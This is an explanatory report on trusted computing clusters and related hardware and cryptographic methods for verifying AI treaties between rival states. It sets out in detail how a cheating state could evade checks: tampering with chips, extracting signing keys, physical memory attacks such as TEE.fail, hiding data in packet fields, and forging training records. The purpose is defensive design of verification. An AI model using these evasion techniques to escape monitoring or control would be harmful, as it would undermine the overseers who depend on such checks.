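# When a trusted computing cluster is worth its cost in verifying AI agreements between rivals

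## What a trusted cluster is and what problem it answers

A trusted cluster is a small, specially secured set of AI chips on which one party to an agreement can test another's claims about its AI work without seeing the models, data or code behind them. Researchers have discussed the idea since 2023, mostly for agreements between states that expect each other to cheat, such as the United States and China. It remains a design, and no government has reported building one for a treaty.

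Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree to test whether a large AI model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain before deploying it widely, and not to deploy one that fails. A trains a model, says it passed the tests, and makes it available to the public. B wants to know whether the model really passed. A could settle this by giving B the weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), but they are the main product of a very expensive training run, and B could keep a copy. If A offers only its word, B has a reason to skip its own tests, because a state that holds back alone falls behind. B faces the same problem when it has to convince A.

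B could learn something by testing A's public product from the outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, points out that such tests would miss models that A uses only internally, for instance in cyber operations, and most of what matters about how the public model was made. A dishonest developer might also recognize B's test questions and rig the answers. A proper inspection therefore requires access to A's secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, meaning that states believe the openness needed to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure. A trusted cluster is an attempt to avoid this tradeoff by examining the secrets inside a sealed facility that releases only a verdict.

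### Prover, Verifier, declaration, commitment

The terms Prover and Verifier come from computer security. The Prover is the party whose AI work is being checked and who owns the chips that did it. The Verifier is the party that checks the Prover's claims, or a body acting for that party. A Prover can be a company or a government, and a Verifier can be a rival's agency or an international body. In a treaty like the one between A and B, each state is both. Besides safety tests, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims about the properties of a training run, the uses of a finished model and the amount of computing power behind it, among other things.

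A check starts from the Prover's declaration, a confidential account of the workloads its chips ran (computing jobs, such as training a model or answering users' requests) and the models, data and code those jobs used. A complete declaration contains what A refused to hand over, so the Verifier receives commitments to the declaration rather than the declaration itself.

A commitment is a short string computed from a file by a publicly known function called a cryptographic hash. In the notation h = H(x), the file x might be a terabyte of weights and the commitment h a few dozen characters. In practice, nobody can recover the weights from h or find a different file x′ for which H(x′) = h. If A sends B the hash of its model in March and brings a model to a test in June, hashing the second model shows whether it is the same one. A therefore has to fix its record before learning which part B will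 check. Somebody still has to test the record, because A can commit to a false one as easily as to an honest one.

### Four things the Verifier must establish

What would B have to know before it could be confident that A kept the rule? Baker and colleagues start from the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that a state's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete, and divide the job into four subgoals:

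- **1.A: A describes its declared work truthfully.** The model that A presents really came out of the training run that A reports, and the answers that users receive really come from that model.
- **1.B: The declared work meets the rules.** The model passes the agreed tests.
- **2.A: A's known data centers did nothing else of any size.** A did not train a second, untested model on the same chips.
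- **2.B: A has no hidden data centers.** There is no large stock of chips, in one place or scattered over many, that B has never heard of.

All of this concerns large-scale work only, which the paper defines as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. Within that limit the logic is deductive: if all four statements are true, A cannot have broken the rule. In practice B will hold each of them with some probability, and a Prover who wants to cheat will pick the subgoal where B is weakest. The chance of catching a violation is then roughly

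P(detection) ≈ min(p₁ₐ, p₁ᵦ, p₂ₐ, p₂ᵦ),

where each p is the chance that B's methods for that subgoal would expose a violation there. A Verifier with 95% on three of them and 20% on the fourth has about 20% overall. (The approximation ignores a Prover who spreads several small violations over different subgoals.)

A trusted cluster serves 1.A and 1.B directly. For 1.A, the two sides rerun part of a declared workload on the cluster to check whether it gives the result A claimed, a procedure called re-execution. For 1.B, they run the agreed safety tests there on the declared model. The two depend on each other, because a perfect score is no evidence that the deployed model is safe if A brought a less dangerous one to the test. The cluster can confirm that a model scored below a threshold on a test, but no hardware can show whether the test captures the danger. That is a separate scientific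 question, and Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as an unsolved problem of its own.

The cluster can help with 2.A but can't achieve it alone. The usual approach is a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting. In an invented example, A's known data centers hold 10,000 chips and B checks a 90-day period, which makes 900,000 chip-days. If the declared workloads should have taken 870,000 chip-days, 30,000 remain unexplained. That is as much as 1,000 chips could do in a month, which is below the large-scale threshold. The cluster can confirm that the declared workloads are genuine and analyze the measurements, but the measurements have to come from power meters on the chips or network taps at A's sites. Network taps are devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing along a cable. The cluster does not help with 2.B, so a Verifier has to find hidden data centers by other means,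 such as tracking chips from the factory onward.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "trusted cluster" goes back at least to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes a way to detect forbidden training runs. The Prover's chips save snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments, and the Prover must account for each snapshot with a "training transcript" containing the data, the settings and the intermediate versions of the model. At first the Verifier sees only hashes of the transcript. Later the Verifier gives those hashes to the cluster, and the Prover supplies the files. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, retrains chosen stretches of the run, compares the outcome with the snapshot and reports "passed" or "failed".

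Shavit asked for "a set of chips that both parties trust", with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so that nothing could leak during the check or remain afterward. A trusted third party could maintain the cluster or, if none exists, the Prover and the Verifier could oversee it together. Shavit also saw uses outside treaties, such as letting auditors examine a company's model without being able to leak its weights, and compared the cluster to the secured centers where the US Census Bureau lets researchers work with sensitive records. Shavit warned in a footnote that keeping such clusters compatible with the Provers' own equipment "may prove quite challenging", and suggested in an appendix that a separate cluster for each type of chip might be useful.

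Lennart Heim, later a co-author of the RAND paper, took up the term in his 2024 piece *A Trusted AI Compute Cluster for AI Verification and Evaluation*. Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered a more hostile setting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They suggested reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other under a bilateral agreement while well-resourced state agencies tried to defeat the checks. They wanted a "mutually trusted data center" for re-running declared workloads, called such infrastructure "a tall order", and listed it among the mechanisms whose development has to start early.

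Harack and colleagues based their proposal on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that treaties may have to cover those uses. Their version is a "neutral mutually verified data center", which the parties build, maintain and secure together and in which neither can see the data. The Prover's own data centers produce commitments to everything they process. The Prover then reveals the true data inside the neutral facility, where the Verifier can run secret tests on it. They think such a scheme could work within a few years if governments make a serious effort, but they also say that nobody has yet worked out a realistic roadmap to the neutral data center.

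More recent work has focused on the evidence supplied to the facility. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting network taps on every data cable between a data center and the outside world and hashing all the data that passes through. An auditor could later pick a hash and demand that the Prover send the original data to a "privacy-preserving verification facility". This would provide raw evidence for subgoals 1.A and 1.B, but the auditor would still need somewhere to examine it.

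### Trusted by whom?

These proposals use similar words for two different arrangements, and the difference considerably affects what a cluster would cost. The Verifier needs any such cluster to have integrity, meaning that the machines run the agreed check and report its true result. The Prover needs confidentiality, meaning that nothing leaves the cluster except the result.

Baker and colleagues meet the two demands separately, in a design that can be called a Verifier-supplied cluster. The Verifier provides, guards and operates the chips and other equipment, so it has its own grounds for believing the output. The Prover does not have to trust the chips, because it monitors their use and controls their surroundings, especially every channel through which information could get out. If the chips contain a backdoor, a hidden function that secretly copies A's model, the copy cannot leave the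 cluster as long as the Prover's controls hold.

In a jointly trusted cluster, both sides rely on the same hardware. The neutral data center of Harack and colleagues comes closest to this arrangement. Each side must make sure the other has planted nothing in the hardware, which is hard with advanced chips because nobody can examine a finished chip's full structure without destroying it. The benefit is that both sides have reason to accept the cluster's results. By contrast, if a cluster supplied by the Verifier reports "failed", the Prover can object that the result came from the Verifier's own machine, and other countries have no good way to tell who is right.

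The literature is often unclear about which of the two an author means. Shavit writes of chips that both parties trust, but that design protects the Prover mainly by having no network connection and no storage. Scher and Thiergart use "mutually trusted" to mean that all parties are confident the facility will not leak, which is the Prover's half of the problem. The RAND paper's summary describes clusters that the parties can "mutually" secure, but its fuller description leaves the chips to the Verifier. So the judgment that mutual trust is hard to achieve may apply much less to a cluster whose hardware only one side has to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) goes further and requires no shared trust in the computing hardware. Each side brings machines that it alone trusts, both re-run the work, and they cross-check the results.

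### How much trust is left

Whether anyone needs a separate cluster depends on whom the Verifier can trust. An easy case is a regulator checking a company in its own country. The regulator can demand records and seek fines or prison sentences for false ones, and it usually has no reason to think the chip maker is colluding with the company. It can then rely on confidential computing, a chip feature meant to keep data hidden from the machine's owner and to prove which program ran. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has already used this in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

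Allied states have less legal power over each other's companies than over their own, but they tend to buy from the same suppliers and share intelligence. They are most likely to worry that a firm will cheat without its own government's knowledge.

When wary rivals make an agreement, each suspects that the other's government may cheat. Shavit models such a government, which he calls the Prover, as a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects to stay undetected. Arms control has long worked with parties of this sort. Under the START treaties, Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles at random in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. A wary rival may still accept some things without checking them, for example that a chip designer with customers worldwide would not sabotage its own product to help one government cheat.

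Under extremely low trust, each side assumes that the other's government, chip designers, manufacturers and cloud companies all act together against the Verifier. Baker and colleagues plan for this case, and several of the computer security experts they interviewed said it differs from the threats they normally study. Security engineers usually gain assurance by trusting somebody in the chain. For example, a Verifier who trusts the chip's designer can believe the activity counters built into the chip, and one who trusts the cloud company can believe its logs. In this case the Verifier can trust nobody in the chain, and a Prover with a state's resources and physical control of the chips may be able to defeat their security features. The Prover is still a covert adversary, one that wants to avoid exposure. A state that did not mind exposure would have no use for the treaty, and under these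 schemes a refusal to cooperate already counts as a sign of guilt.

One side may be able to trust more than the other. For example, A could be the United States and B China, with both running their models on chips from the American company NVIDIA. An American Verifier in a Chinese data center distrusts the operator but may well trust the chip designer. A Chinese Verifier in an American data center has to assume that the designer and the operator work together. A design that both governments would sign has to satisfy the one that can trust less, which in this example is China.

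## How tampering undermines checks that run on the inspected party's hardware

State B would not need a trusted cluster if A's own chips could produce records that B had reason to believe. Baker and colleagues describe a way this might work, in which the chips would sign a workload certificate for each workload. The certificate is a short statement that certain code and data produced a certain model, or that a certain model produced a certain answer. B would check the signatures, and nobody would have to build a second facility or move A's weights there. A record made inside the chip also shows the computation directly, whereas B would have to infer it from power meters and network taps. If the chips were secure, certificates could serve subgoals 1.A, 1.B and 2.A together, and Baker and colleagues think they could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method.

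Much of the technology is already on sale. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes private AI services from Apple, Google and WhatsApp that use it to show customers that the company cannot read their messages. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the protected area of a chip in which such a service runs.)

### How a chip certifies its own work

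When the machine is switched on, the chip first runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in its memory. This program loads the next piece of software, checks that it carries a digital signature from an approved party, and stops if it does not. Each piece then checks the next, up to the operating system, in a chain called secure boot. Since the operating system controls what the chip may do afterward, B could insist on one that logs every workload. B has to believe that the permanent program is the one the manufacturer describes, that A cannot skip or disable the checks, and that the approving party has never signed software designed to help A cheat. The approving party is normally the chip's vendor, though Baker and colleagues think the Verifier might be able to take over that role.

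While starting up, the chip also keeps a record of what it loaded. It hashes each piece of software s and mixes the result into a running value r, which later software cannot overwrite:

r(new) = H( r(old), H(s) ).

A change to any piece of software changes the final value, so B can compare that value with the one an honest start would produce. To rely on this comparison, B has to know which source code produces the honest value and believe that the record covers everything that affects the machine's behavior, including settings outside the program. Gloria Z considers gaps in this coverage perhaps the most likely way for the scheme to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized them in its audit of WhatsApp's system. An adversary who finds such a gap can exploit it without breaking any cryptography. Even a complete record of the start does not prove what the machine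 runs later.

B learns the value of r from a message that A could forge, so the chip has to sign the message. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip and vouches for that key with its own signature. B has to believe that nobody at the factory kept a copy of the key, that A cannot read it out of the chip, and that the manufacturer has never vouched for a key outside a genuine chip. Gloria Z finds this the hardest part to accept, because anyone who holds a chip's key can sign false reports without having the chip.

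B can now check the machine from a distance, through an exchange called attestation. B sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs and returns both that number and r, so B can tell that A has not replayed an old report. B still has to trust that the reports cover all of A's computing. One server can run several isolated programs side by side, and a report on one of them reveals nothing about the others. Gloria Z gives a rough example of a data center with 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1% of that capacity went unreported, in about 100 days A could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.

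With confidential computing, the chip also encrypts what it keeps in memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. In a safety test, A would supply its model weights and B its secret test questions, both encrypted. Both parties would read the test program in advance and release their decryption keys only after attestation showed that this program was running. The chip would then sign the result. B has to believe that A, which owns the machine, cannot see the questions or alter the result. B could also use its questions to extract more than a test result, which A can limit by allowing the program to output only "pass" or "fail".

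### When the owner is a rival state

Confidential computing began as a way for customers who rent computers from a cloud company to keep its administrators from looking at their data. In that setting, locked cages and cameras deter most people who might open a machine, and the cloud company has a reputation to protect. In a treaty between rivals, the party under suspicion controls the cages and cameras, so they can't be relied on to stop it from tampering.

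A state also has more time and more people than a dishonest employee. It can buy extra copies of the same chip and practice on them in private, ruining as many as it likes, because B can only detect damage to the machines it inspects. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a company would involve only a few trusted employees in tampering for fear of whistleblowers, while a state might assign hundreds of specialists to it. States may also influence the companies that design, make and transport the hardware. The table sorts the resulting threats by the stage at which they arise, with countermeasures from the two papers.

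| Stage | What a hostile state could arrange | What the Verifier could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The chip contains a deliberate weakness, or its stated performance is false | Review the full design and compare the chip's speed with that of known chips |
| Manufacture | Finished chips differ from the agreed design, or somebody copies the signing keys | Oversee production, take apart and scan a random sample, and cancel suspect keys |
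| Delivery | Somebody swaps or alters parts between the factory and the data center | Track a random sample of chips from the factory onward |
| Operation | The owner tampers with machines, exploits an unpatched flaw or secretly connects extra chips | Use seals, cameras and surprise inspections |

Random sampling works well against large-scale tampering. If A has altered a fraction f of its chips and B examines n of them, the chance that B picks at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If B examines 30 chips, that chance is about 96% when 10% of the chips are altered, but only 3% when one in a thousand is. The calculation assumes that B would recognize an altered chip, and recognizing one can require removing and scanning up to 100 layers with features a few nanometers across.

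Sampling does not help against a weakness that the designer added on purpose, because the fault is in the agreed design and every chip matches it. When the Verifier distrusts the designer, Baker and colleagues therefore require separate checks that the finished chip matches its design and that the design contains no backdoor. Much research on hardware security assumes an honest designer and addresses only threats from the factory. A Chinese Verifier of American chips cannot assume the designer is honest, nor can it rely on the manufacturer to vouch for the keys.

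### The security record of existing chips

Baker and colleagues list six reasons to doubt that current AI chips could withstand such an opponent. The industry has a mixed track record. It also often neglects good security practice; for instance, it rarely invites leading outside laboratories to attack its products. The other four reasons would remain even if companies improved their habits: security competes with speed, the Verifier may distrust the suppliers, the Prover controls the chips' surroundings, and nobody can repair most hardware flaws after manufacture. A serious flaw could force the Prover to replace its chips, and any comparison with a trusted cluster should include that cost.

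One hardware expert told Petrie and Aarne that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a part reserved for security functions) they had got hold of. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Breaking secure boot on iPhones was common in the early and mid-2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date. NVIDIA's AI chips have no separate security module. A processor that also does other work handles security instead, though Petrie and Aarne report that NVIDIA appears to have checked that processor's security code by mathematical proof.

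According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. (The root of trust is the part of a chip that boot checks and signatures depend on.) Other figures for that year suggest how the total divides. SecurityWeek reports seven flaws in Intel's root-of-trust firmware, the low-level software that runs there. Bryant, in *2024 Intel Product Security Report Released*, says AMD had 4.4 times as many, or about 31. That leaves 17 for confidential computing or, at Bryant's ratio of 1.8 to 1, about eleven for AMD and six for Intel. If these estimates are right, more than two-thirds of the flaws were in the root of trust, which everything else relies on. Intel (2026) also gives a figure of 55, but that is a separate count of flaws in AMD's confidential computing firmware alone from 2023 to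 2025, compared with 31 for Intel.

These totals are weak evidence of how easily a state could break a particular chip, because Intel is assessing a competitor and a company that searches harder will report more flaws. But they show that researchers were still steadily finding flaws in products already on the market. A state laboratory that found one would have no reason to report it.

*Breaking the Root of Trust* (Bryant, 2026) analyzes five failures in AMD processors that together affect most of the steps B would rely on. EntrySign let attackers pass off forged updates to a processor's lowest-level code as genuine. RMPocalypse and StackWarp undermined the isolation between a protected program and the machine's operator. A fault in random number generation could make secret keys guessable. SinkClose, which researchers presented in 2024, let attackers enter a highly privileged mode on processors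 dating back to 2006. Bryant, who works for Intel, adds that nobody outside the company has found comparable failures on Intel's latest platforms.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack that requires attaching equipment to the server's memory. It defeated the protection on newer servers from both Intel and AMD, while two other attacks from that year, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only against an older type of memory. SecurityWeek reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000. The researchers could also break attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips, because that attestation depends on protected programs running on Intel or AMD processors.

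None of the three vendors promises to stop this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security advisory, repeats the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix because it also considers them out of scope. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed NVIDIA's product in April 2025, NVIDIA did not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering either. Excluding these attacks is defensible for products that run in guarded cloud data centers, but a treaty Verifier would need the products to withstand them.

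Gloria Z, who is otherwise optimistic about the technology, calls extracting keys this way "relatively low-hanging fruit" in a treaty setting. She is optimistic because she thinks most of the flaws can be fixed. Companies that want to sell private AI services have a commercial reason to repair software, publish designs and invite attacks on their products. That seems right for ordinary flaws, but the commercial reason weakens against more capable opponents. Gloria Z concedes that a company gains little from making its service robust against extreme adversaries.

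### A separate guard beside the chip

A more ambitious reply is to add dedicated hardware instead of relying on the AI chip's own security. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, flexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, and want it to resist even highly motivated states. Their proposal is the strongest case for keeping the check on the Prover's premises.

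In this design, a sealed enclosure holds one or more AI chips and a much simpler chip, the guarantee processor. In the most robust version, the guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chips. It checks whether the workload followed the rules and signs a statement such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", without revealing the details. Sensors in the enclosure detect intrusion. One option is a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change when it is disturbed. If the sensors detected an intrusion, the device would erase its signing key and could also destroy the AI chips. For verification alone, Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, provided that inspectors can examine it.

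The arrangement would address several problems on Baker and colleagues' list. B could treat the AI chip as a black box and would not have to trust its designer. The guarantee processor can be much slower than an AI chip, so its designers could put security first and publish the whole design without giving away trade secrets. A and B could obtain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on each and accept the majority result. Updates could repair software faults and change the rules. Some versions could be installed in existing servers, for example in place of the card that connects a chip to the network.

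Some components of tamper-resistant hardware already exist. Gloria Z points to open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and notes that some are used in commercial products. Petrie and Aarne found four enclosed devices on the market with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a security standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers did break an older IBM device of the same kind. The flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe uses detailed measurements of a chip's power consumption, so it provides little evidence that an enclosure would keep a state out. In April 2025, they still listed a tamper-evident enclosure and a trustworthy guarantee processor as projects to be done. In June 2026, Gloria Z still judged other hardware approaches to be further from production than the confidential computing now on sale.

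Certified enclosures designed for small cryptographic devices are hard to scale up to AI chips, which run much hotter and need much more maintenance. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air, liquid or heat has to cross the sealed boundary. The hardware also fails often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. If technicians have to open an enclosure after a failure, B has to distinguish the repair from an attack. Operators could instead put spare chips in each enclosure and leave it shut, but a larger enclosure has more surface to attack, and a successful attack would compromise more chips.

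Tampering could also happen during design. A and B would both want a say in designing the hardware used to check their compliance, and either could use that role to introduce a subtle weakness known only to its own specialists. Petrie and Aarne admit that protecting confidently against this may be very difficult.

They also say that national attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. An enclosure can still be useful even if it can be broken. To hide a large training run, A might have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving traces that a random inspection would find. If opening each one is expensive and carries some risk of discovery, A may decide not to cheat. But opening a single enclosure might be enough to steal B's secret test questions. The deterrence argument depends on the cost per device, which Petrie and Aarne say is difficult to estimate. A convincing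 estimate would require attacks by teams with a state's resources, and a state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the result secret.

Cameras and guards could make up for some of this uncertainty. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, suggests linking the chips' attestations to tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can check, to extend the protection to the whole building. The cameras would still be in A's building, but A would have to defeat them as well as the chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a version built into new AI chips would take roughly four to eight years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to displace older chips from frontier development.

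### What B gains by using another machine

According to Baker and colleagues, a Verifier needs the most demanding protections when it relies on hardware that the Prover operates and that comes from suppliers the Verifier distrusts. A's AI chips could easily fit that description. If B supplies a trusted cluster instead, A can no longer practice tampering on a copy of the hardware and then open the real hardware in private. B can also look for suppliers it trusts, and it can run the same check on chips from different suppliers and compare the answers, which would expose a backdoor active in only one supplier's chips. Backdoors in the cluster's own chips remain a concern, but A would have to trigger them in machines that B guards.

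The gain is limited to work that A declares. The meters and taps used to detect undeclared work stay on A's premises, where A can try to tamper with them. However, they are much simpler than AI chips, and B can help design them.

If B relies on certificates to check A's declared work and A learns to forge them, B has nothing left to check, since a forged signature looks the same as a real one. A trusted cluster checks a declaration by re-executing the work on B's machines, and A can't use its control over its own chips to change what those machines compute.

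## How declared AI work is recorded, sampled and re-run

Because A has to commit to its record before it learns what B will check, most of the procedure happens well before any data reach the trusted cluster:

1. A's data center does some work, such as answering a user's request or training a model for an hour.
2. While the work goes on, B receives commitments to what went in and what came out.
3. Weeks or months later, B picks some of those commitments at random.
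4. A brings the files behind them to the cluster, which hashes the files and confirms that they match.
5. The cluster does the same work again and compares its result with A's.

A has to keep the files for as long as the agreement requires, and a challenge that it cannot answer counts against it.

### Recording the work as it happens

Evidence taken from the data passing through the cables is stronger than hashes that A makes of its own files and sends to B, because nothing would connect those hashes to what the chips were doing.

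The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose are part of a Secure Gateway Device for data centers that answer users' requests. The device sits just inside the point where the center decrypts incoming traffic. It hashes the traffic's contents in groups of packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and sends B only the hashes, over a separate optical fiber.

The two sides do not need a processor that both trust. A passive splitter, a glass component that divides a beam of light, gives A a copy of everything that travels to B. A can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. B has its own splitters to check what A's parts of the device are doing, and optical isolators keep A from interfering with B's branch of the fiber.

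Even when the contents are hashed, A can hide messages in packet fields that the sender can fill almost freely, such as port numbers. Choosing port 5001 instead of port 5000 can convey one bit, which at 1,000 connections per second adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers. A and B produce the numbers jointly, because either side could hide messages in numbers it chose alone. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines the two. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message too.

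Suppose each packet contains one token (a word or part of a word) and each hash covers 150 packets. One user receives an answer of 120 tokens and the next an answer of 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If B challenges that hash, A must deliver both requests and both answers, and the cluster must rebuild exactly those 150 packets. Grouping more packets under each hash leaves fewer hashes to store but more work to redo for each challenge. Very small groups would endanger A's secrets. If each hash covered one token and nothing unpredictable, B could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary in advance, then read the answers by matching hashes. Cankaya and colleagues suggest that groups of ten tokens or more would prevent this.

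The design assumes that inspectors make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the building, that the traffic is mainly text answers to outside customers, and that A stores all of it. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit how much someone could hide in incoming requests. A tap at the edge of the data center does not record the computing inside, so A could still run a secret job there, though it would struggle to get the result out.

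Taps between the chips would show more but are much harder to build. Baker and colleagues estimate that data from a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, depending on the tap's location. Such taps could therefore store only random samples. The links closest to the chips are also proprietary, and adding a tap would mean redesigning them.

Nobody has reported a hardware test of the Secure Gateway Device. The only measured speed comes from a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second, roughly 1/2,500 of the speed of a single fast link at the edge of a data center. Cankaya and colleagues think ordinary engineering can close this gap. Other teams have built devices that scrub traffic at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange already uses dozens of taps to timestamp trades. For a center with 100,000 chips,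 Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the center. This estimate assumes very wasteful storage, with some 200 bytes of packaging for every token.

A tap at the edge reveals little about training, because a large dataset goes in and a finished model comes out months later. The evidence for training is mainly checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights that developers already save in case something breaks. A hashes each checkpoint as it appears, along with the data used since the previous one, and immediately sends B the hashes. This adds little work. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) report in *Verde* that hashing a model of eight billion parameters and its training state took about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. A could still invent the checkpoints,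 so B needs the further tests described below.

### How many samples B needs

Re-running everything would require about as much computing as A used in the first place. Sampling is far cheaper, and the formula is the same as for inspecting chips. If a share f of the segments is false and B checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of false segments | Segments checked | Chance of catching at least one |
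|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

The formula does not include the total number of segments, so B needs no more checks for a million segments than for ten thousand. This is why the cluster can be much smaller than the data centers it checks. But the same percentage amounts to more work in a larger center. In a center with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is what 100 chips can do, and B may not be willing to overlook that much. To keep the chance of detection at 95%, B needs about 3/f checks, so halving the share it tolerates doubles the number of checks.

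The formula assumes that B chooses at random, in a way A cannot predict or influence, and that a false segment always fails the check. The first assumption can conflict with privacy. Storing every user's conversation for months is risky, so Baker and colleagues consider letting B sample the hashes straight away, with A keeping only the files B has picked. But A would then learn early which jobs B will look at, and could, for example, submit a job repeatedly until B picked one copy.

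The assumption that false segments always fail is harder to satisfy. If a false segment fails only half the time, 300 checks at f = 1% have a 78% chance of catching A, instead of 95%. Honest segments can also fail by accident. If one in a thousand does, 3,000 checks of an honest A have a 95% chance of producing at least one alarm. A single failure therefore cannot count as proof of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest that B repeat the computation, ask A to explain, and then sample more heavily where doubt remains.

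### Re-running a stretch of training

The method for training began as an answer to a different problem: how could a developer prove that it had trained a model that somebody else claims to own? Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log of their training. Every k steps the developer saves the weights, and for each step it notes the settings and which pieces of data it used. It also publishes a hash of the data, which it may reveal later. The checker loads a saved checkpoint W(t), repeats the next k steps with the same data, and obtains its own version W′(t+k). It accepts the segment if

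d( W′(t+k), W(t+k) ) ≤ δ,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance for small differences between honest runs.

Jia and colleagues re-ran the segments in which the weights had changed most, rather than a random sample, because a forger who takes shortcuts tends to leave large jumps. Their forger is a thief who wants to fake a training run with less computation than a real one takes. State A would be a more difficult opponent because it really did train the model, has plenty of computing power, and wants to conceal only what it used or did along the way. The original scheme soon proved vulnerable even to weaker forgers, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) was among the papers that attacked it.

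*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapts the method to a developer who lies about its data. It requires a record to be faithful, meaning that the declared steps lead from each checkpoint to the next, and unique, meaning that A could not have found a different dataset that leads to the same model. Re-running tests only faithfulness. In the crudest forgery, A declares that its "random" starting weights were those of the finished model, so there is no training to re-run and B learns nothing about the data.

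To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take the choice of starting point away from the developer. A computes a number s, called a seed, from the data themselves:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r ).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of data, ∘ means joining them end to end, and r is a short number that A may choose, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure then turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If A alters a single letter anywhere in the dataset, both change completely. A therefore cannot pick convenient starting weights or arrange the data to steer the model toward weights it already has.

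### False records and how to expose them

Even with uniqueness, A can fake some of the checkpoints and hope that B re-runs other segments. Suppose a record has 1,000 segments and only one is false. If B re-runs 300 of them at random, it will miss the false one 70% of the time. B needs a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every segment.

Choi and colleagues found one in the way models memorize. A model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. Just after training on a text, a model usually predicts it somewhat better than similar texts it has never seen, and the advantage then fades. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W, they compute

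M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen data) − (loss on d).

If the record is honest, M should rise sharply at the checkpoint right after the training on d. Testing 1% of the data in each segment is enough, and Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training run. B can combine these tests with a plot of how far the weights moved in each segment, and save the compute-heavy re-runs for segments that look odd. The table lists the forgeries that Choi and colleagues considered.

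| False record | What A does | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen start | Presents weights close to the finished model as random | The seed dictates the starting weights |
| Arranged data | Makes up or reorders data to steer the training | The seed dictates the order |
| Gluing | Joins the beginning of one run to the end of another | The weights jump, and memory of earlier data stops at the join |
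| Interpolation | Covers the jump with averages of the two runs | The averaged checkpoints have not memorized their declared data |
| Added data | Trains on extra data that it does not declare | The weights move too far, and a re-run ends elsewhere |
| Omitted data | Declares data that it never used | The model has not memorized part of the declared data |

The tests were tried on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using a training run of 18 segments. In one experiment, data was secretly added to a single segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or an extra 5% of computer code. The memorization test did not detect the addition, because B cannot test a model on data it does not know about. But the weights had moved suspiciously far, and re-running the segment confirmed the fraud. A could try to disguise the movement by leaving out some declared data to make room for the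 secret data, but the memorization test could then detect that declared data was missing.

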